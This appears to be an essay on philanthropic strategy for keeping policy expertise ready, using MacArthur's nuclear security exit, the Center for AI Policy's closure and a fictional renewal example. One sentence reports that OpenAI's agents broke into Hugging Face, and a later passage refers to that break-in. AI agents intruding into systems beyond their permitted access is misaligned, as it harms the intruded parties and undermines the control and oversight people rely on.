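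The later part did not hold up. The United States had withdrawn from three agreements, including the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Work on a treaty to end the production of bomb material had stalled, and ORS Impact doubted that the grantees were well placed to address the causes. It saw no clear way to reach a stable regime by 2025 unless the political situation improved and the foundation changed its strategy.

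The consultants suggested that the explanation might be a hostile political environment, data too thin to reveal the grants' effects, or gaps in the strategy's reasoning. A funder might respond to the first by waiting, to the second by measuring better, and to the third by changing the strategy. None of the three is by itself a reason to leave the field. The published findings also came with a warning that they were not an assessment of the wider nuclear field or of the grantees' work in general.

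### Why MacArthur left

Every MacArthur Big Bet has a time limit and a midpoint review, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who worked on MacArthur's nuclear security programme, wrote that they couldn't see how it would reach its ambitious goals within the Big Bet's timeframe. One analyst of nuclear philanthropy believes that internal politics and shifting priorities mattered more than results in the decision to end the funding. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it.

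The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* asks why the board didn't choose other nuclear goals with better prospects. The association had an obvious interest in the answer, since $400,000 of its $1.6 million budget came from MacArthur. It is still a good question, because ORS Impact had listed openings for further work, such as supporting the Non-Proliferation Treaty and managing the risks of new types of reactor.

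Estimates of MacArthur's share of the field's funding vary. In Bender's Politico article *‘A big blow’* (2021), Matthew Bunn of Harvard puts it at 40 to 55 per cent of all non-government funding for nuclear policy worldwide. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, gives about $15 million out of $47 million a year, or roughly a third. Part of the gap comes from different estimates of how much MacArthur gave. Inside Philanthropy puts the figure at around $20 million a year, which would be 43 per cent of Toma's total.

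Toma, who ran an association of peace and security funders, predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain", but expected the field to lose only about $5 million a year after 2023 because Longview Philanthropy planned to give around $10 million. That 11 per cent loss would hardly cause one on its own. But new money doesn't necessarily go to the same people, and MacArthur had supported several organisations that had few other major funders.

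### A failing strategy or a useful reserve

Events since 2020 have mostly matched ORS Impact's forecast. Nuclear diplomacy did not stabilise by 2025, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, as the Washington Examiner's *Farewell to arms control* reported. If anything, MacArthur reacted slowly. By 2017 it knew that the new US administration might damage the agreements its plan depended on. It put more money into protecting them, but according to ORS Impact it did not significantly change its methods or expected outcomes.

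The argument against the exit is that a line-of-sight test is bound to undervalue people whom a funder keeps in reserve. Suppose a window for a major arms agreement opens once every ten years on average. The chance of one opening within five years is then 39 per cent, so even the best experts would probably have no chance to contribute to an agreement by a five-year deadline. A funder who applies this test to programmes that keep experts ready will end good ones most of the time.

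Besides noting the lack of a window, ORS Impact questioned whether proposals and dialogues, however good, would ever produce the political will for an agreement. In the terms of the earlier estimate, both the window rate *h* and the team's effect *q* looked low, and waiting longer makes up only for a low *h*. In the four smaller cases, though, governments were actively considering a decision about bomb material, and the grantees were ready and had some influence. This is fairly direct evidence of readiness, but it counted for little in MacArthur's decision because nobody could see how national decisions would add up to a global agreement.

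Bunn believes the Senate might not have ratified New START in 2010 without the groups that MacArthur funded. But MacArthur paid for more than half of Bunn's programme at Harvard, so this is a grantee's view of a close vote, and nobody has tested it as carefully as Soskis examined Nunn-Lugar. The size of the danger can't show whether the grants were worthwhile either. If a nuclear war would cost at least $1 trillion, spending $15 million a year breaks even when it lowers the annual risk by 0.0015 percentage points. Nobody could detect a change that small, and almost any nuclear grant could pass such a test.

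The invasion of Ukraine is weaker evidence about MacArthur's exit than it seems. MacArthur was still making its final grants in February 2022, so the field had not yet faced a crisis without its money. The war made new treaties less likely, but it surely made people who understood Russian nuclear threats more valuable. A programme that aimed to eliminate bomb material did not count that value. Researchers could ask people who were officials in 2022 whom they called for advice and who had paid those people's salaries, but there seems to be no published study that did.

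MacArthur had good reasons to end its programme on bomb material, but the reasons it gave publicly for leaving nuclear security altogether were much weaker. A foundation may reasonably prefer to spend its money on another cause, but Chang and her colleagues compared the programme with its own goals, not with what the money could do elsewhere.

### Three years of final grants

The MacArthur Foundation ended its funding gradually, spending about $30 million on 52 final grants that it called a capstone. It had ORS Impact evaluate those grants too, and the evaluators spoke to 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. The ratings below come from the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024).

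| Purpose | Money and grantees | Rating | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring new people into the field | $5.5M, 13 | Mixed progress | Some won posts and spoke at events, but newcomers were often the first to leave |
| Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | $4.3M, 5 | Some progress | Two years was too short for much new research |
| Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power | $3.1M, 5 | Some progress | Experts on energy and on security still distrusted each other |
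| Preserve core organisations | $12.8M, 10 | Good progress | Nearly half found some replacement money |

"Good progress" is a generous rating for the core organisations, because more than half had found no replacement money and most of the ten doubted that they could carry on as before. A funder who cares about readiness would learn more from knowing how many experts the organisations still employed a year after the last payment.

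More worryingly, a few grantees observed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were leaving first, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. MacArthur was paying to recruit people into a field that was about to lose its largest funder. Some of that $5.5 million might have done more good as salaries for people who had already joined.

MacArthur's staff sensibly concluded that funders should make a concrete plan for ending their funding at the start and discuss it clearly. Some grantees used the notice well. Chang and colleagues describe one that used its multi-year award to get matching money from an individual donor, and another that proposed to use its last grant to endow a permanent fellowship.

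### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy had much less warning. It began pressing the US Congress for strong AI safety laws in 2023, grew to about ten staff and spent roughly $1.6 million a year. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that advocates had wasted an opportunity in 2023 because they had neither a concrete policy nor a network in Washington. The Center was supposed to have both ready for the next opportunity. By spring 2025, when it had about a month's money left, it had held 406 meetings with congressional offices and written a model law with mandatory audits and emergency powers. It had also persuaded three offices to change their draft bills, though none of the three bills passed.

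The Center for AI Policy stopped most of its work and laid off most of its staff in June 2025. It says a small reserve still pays for confidential reviews of important bills and for a grassroots network. Restarting would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or at least $900,000 in total. That monthly cost is higher than the Center's earlier spending. The Center would probably also have to find and train many of its people again.

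The Center's funders may have been right about it. Coefficient Giving praised its policy work but doubted its political skills, and told it that its likely effect did not clear an especially high bar for lobbying groups. A former employee later wrote that the Center had hired too fast, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and was divided over its direction. He also thought that funders in general set the bar for advocacy too high, which could be true even if they were right about the Center.

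Thirteen months after the Center closed, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Members of Congress proposed giving the government power to shut down risky models, and six companies later promised to hire outside auditors. The Center's model law had covered both subjects. This doesn't show that its funders made a mistake, because if a window opens once every five years on average, the chance of one opening within thirteen months was about 20 per cent, and the pledge on audits seems to have come from Mark Zuckerberg anyway. But a funder could cheaply compare the wording of the July bill with the model law, and ask the three offices whom they called instead of the Center.

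It is also unclear what the field lost. MacArthur's exit took money out of nuclear security, whereas the Center's funders stayed in AI safety and supported other groups. The closure may have done little harm if the Center's lobbyists took their contacts to one of those groups. If they left AI policy, the field lost relationships built over several years, some of which a six-month final grant of about $800,000 might have saved.

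### Trained judgment

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, warn against plans like MacArthur's, which set a sequence of interim goals on the way to a large one. They think political change rarely follows that path. An early win can exhaust supporters or mobilize opponents, and a cause can spend decades in what the sociologist Verta Taylor calls "abeyance" before it revives. Their example is the long, quiet work of lawsuits and persuasion before the United States let gay soldiers serve openly.

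They advise funders to judge a whole portfolio over the longest feasible period, and to consider whether a law lasts as well as whether it passes. They also recommend evaluating organisations rather than particular campaigns. A good organisation notices political changes early, understands its opponents and can act together when plans fail. Staff who leave for more prominent employers may even be a sign of success, although they would count as losses against a retention target. To judge an organisation this way, a grant officer has to read its work, stay in the job for years and know whom people in the field listen to.

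This is good advice for a funder with such an officer, but it has limits. MacArthur evaluated a portfolio of 228 grants as a whole, but many of those grants depended on the same few governments, so one American election could damage them together. Spreading money over many grantees gives little protection when they all need the same thing to happen. A long horizon also protects both weak and strong grantees, since either can ask for another ten years.

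Judgment also improves with feedback, and crisis grants provide hardly any. Teles and Schmitt write that conservative foundations' reliance on their officers' judgment has repeatedly proved right. But those foundations also funded the regional law firms that Horowitz criticised, and nobody has counted how often trusted officers were wrong.

### Written criteria

Green-Lowe made the opposite case in 2025, in a series of essays on AI safety funders. He had a strong personal stake in the subject, because several of the largest funders had just turned down his organisation. He had also spent five years helping to run competitions for homelessness funding, in which judges scored every application against published criteria.

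He wants AI safety funders to publish their criteria, give each one a weight and score every application. Funders could still overrule the total if they wrote down why. He argues that this system would expose funders' hidden preferences. He looked at the staff of five large funders and found almost nobody who had made grants outside the effective altruism movement. He suspects that these staff favour researchers because they have mostly worked as researchers themselves. Without criteria, grantees also can't tell what a funder expects until the money stops.

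Some funders already explain part of how they choose grants. Coefficient lists six considerations, including an applicant's track record and strategic judgment, but says it weighs them "holistically". At the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, several managers could score an application from −5 to +5, and the fund would approve it if the average passed a threshold. There are no published criteria for what earns a particular score.

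The best reply to Green-Lowe is that homeless shelters produce results within a year, so a funder can change the scoring if high-scoring shelters leave their beds empty. Green-Lowe himself says that AI governance offers almost no feedback of this kind, so the weights would be guesses that look more precise than they are. Scoring meetings or press coverage would also favour organisations like his, which had plenty of both. He proposes to prevent gaming by scoring the quality of meetings as well as their number, but scoring quality would again depend on somebody's judgment.

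Publishing the reasons for a refusal also has drawbacks. Congressional staff may tell a funder in confidence that a lobbyist annoys them, and they would stop if their comments appeared online. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* describes an experiment in more openness, a platform where funders can see public and expert comments on AI safety projects. The platform should help applicants with fixable problems, but the criticism there will probably be less frank than in a private phone call.

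Evidence from other fields favours structure. William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 comparisons of expert judgment with mechanical rules, mostly about health and behaviour, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). The rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly better in only a few studies. But researchers in those fields could find out what happened to the patients. The nearest example in crisis preparedness, the Global Health Security Index, was a weak guide to how any one country would do in the Covid-19 pandemic.

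Structured scoring can help even when a funder doesn't know the right weights. If one officer's score has a typical random error of 2 points, the average of four independent scores has a typical error of 1. Officers should write down their scores before they talk, so that they don't copy each other's mistakes. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all four share, so it helps to include someone who has worked in a legislature. A funder can therefore fix the questions and keep a record of the scores, but leave the answers to people who know the politics.

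### A procedure for renewal

A funder can settle most of this on two or three pages when she first makes the grant.

1. Write down the expected window and pathway. Say what kind of event might open it, which officials would then decide, and how the grantee's work would reach them. Add the chance that no window opens before the next renewal, so that a quiet year comes as no surprise.
2. Check readiness every year. Run a surprise exercise, ask officials whom they would call, and test the draft against the latest incidents. Have at least one person who did not choose the grant do the scoring.
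3. Name the findings that would end support. "No law passed" should not be among them unless a window opened. The list should include good news, such as another organisation doing the job better.
4. Separate upkeep from growth. Upkeep pays the people who maintain something the funder would want in a crisis, and growth has to make its own case. Upkeep also has a minimum. Toma describes funders who keep a favourite grantee on "philanthropic life-support", with enough money to survive but too little to do its work well.
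5. Plan the exit. Agree how much notice the grantee will get, who might employ the staff, and where the records will go.

This procedure would have changed MacArthur's 2017 review. The foundation's assumption of a fairly stable set of treaties had failed, so it would have had to lower its estimated chance of reaching an agreement by 2030 and say what purpose the experts served besides helping to reach one.

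### Renewing the Harbour Institute

In December 2026 the fictional Harbour Institute asks its main donor for $3.6 million a year for three years. Its twelve staff cost $2.4 million a year, and the other $1.2 million would double its fellowship.

The donor first considers the policy window. Members of both parties have proposed a board to review AI incidents, and if their bill doesn't pass before the old Congress ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it. The institute's draft could supply the details. She set *q* at 0.0075 after the scorecard and doubled the decay rate to 30 per cent after the break-in. With the other base-case numbers unchanged, the institute's readiness is worth $13.6 million if it decays and $30 million if upkeep stops the decay. Upkeep is therefore worth about $4.1 million a year.

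She finds that five of the twelve staff do most of this upkeep. They revise the draft, answer technical questions and keep in touch with committees, at a cost of $1.2 million. The other seven run the fellowship and publications. She thinks her next-best grant would return three dollars of benefit for each dollar spent.

| Part of the budget | Cost a year | Benefit for each dollar | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
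| Five staff who maintain the draft and contacts | $1.2M | $3.40 | Renew for one year |
| Seven staff on the fellowship and publications | $1.2M | Unknown | Leave to reserves and other donors |
| Doubling the fellowship | $1.2M | Unknown | Decline |
| A former Republican committee aide, whom the institute did not ask for | $0.25M | $5 | Add for one year |

The aide's salary is growth money, meant to get more Republican offices to think of calling the institute. Only one in ten did. Suppose the aide has a one-in-four chance of raising the probability that legislators would use the draft from 15 to 25 per cent. Success would add $20 million to the value of a well-maintained institute, so the expected gain is $5 million. Paying the aide until a window opens would cost about $1 million.

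The fellowship may well be worth funding, but as a training programme, not because of this draft law.

The decision to renew is close. If the chance that legislators would use the draft were 13 per cent instead of 15, the return on the five salaries would fall below three dollars for each dollar spent. A bigger worry is that the draft went out of date even when the institute had twelve paid staff, so paying salaries doesn't guarantee upkeep. If her money only halves the decay rate, the return drops to about one dollar. If her next-best grant returned ten dollars, nothing in the table would qualify.

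She therefore offers $1.45 million for one year and tells the institute what would change her mind:

| Finding by December 2027 | Why it matters | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The draft takes more than 60 days to cover a new type of incident | Her money isn't stopping the decay | End support |
| The team fails two surprise exercises | Even odds that it is strong fall to 8% | End support |
| No more than 2 of 20 Republican offices name the institute | The aide probably hasn't helped | Stop paying the aide and recalculate *q* |
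| The serious objection from the hostile review has no answer by June | The law might do harm | Stop promoting the draft at once |
| Congress creates a sound review board | Most of the benefit has arrived | Help staff move to the board |

These rules will sometimes be wrong. If strong teams pass 80 per cent of the time and weak teams 30 per cent, as assumed earlier, ending support after two failures would drop 4 per cent of strong teams and 49 per cent of weak ones. She has also doubled the sample of Republican offices from ten to twenty. If a quarter of all such offices would call the institute, a sample of ten would include one or none of them 24 per cent of the time. A sample of twenty would include two or fewer 9 per cent of the time.

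The institute has $2.8 million in reserves. She asks it to set aside $600,000, enough to pay the five core staff for six months if she ends the grant. The remaining $2.2 million would pay the other seven staff for almost two years while the fellowship looks for another donor.

The exit plan also has to keep the work usable. The institute will give its dated drafts, objections and replies to a university library and another policy group, along with the details of contacts who consent. At the Center for AI Policy, one departing employee compiled internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a successor. The donor could also pay a few former staff a total of $100,000 a year to update the draft and, with their new employers' written consent, take leave in a crisis. On her estimates, this would return about $4 for every $1 spent if it preserved a tenth of the institute's readiness.
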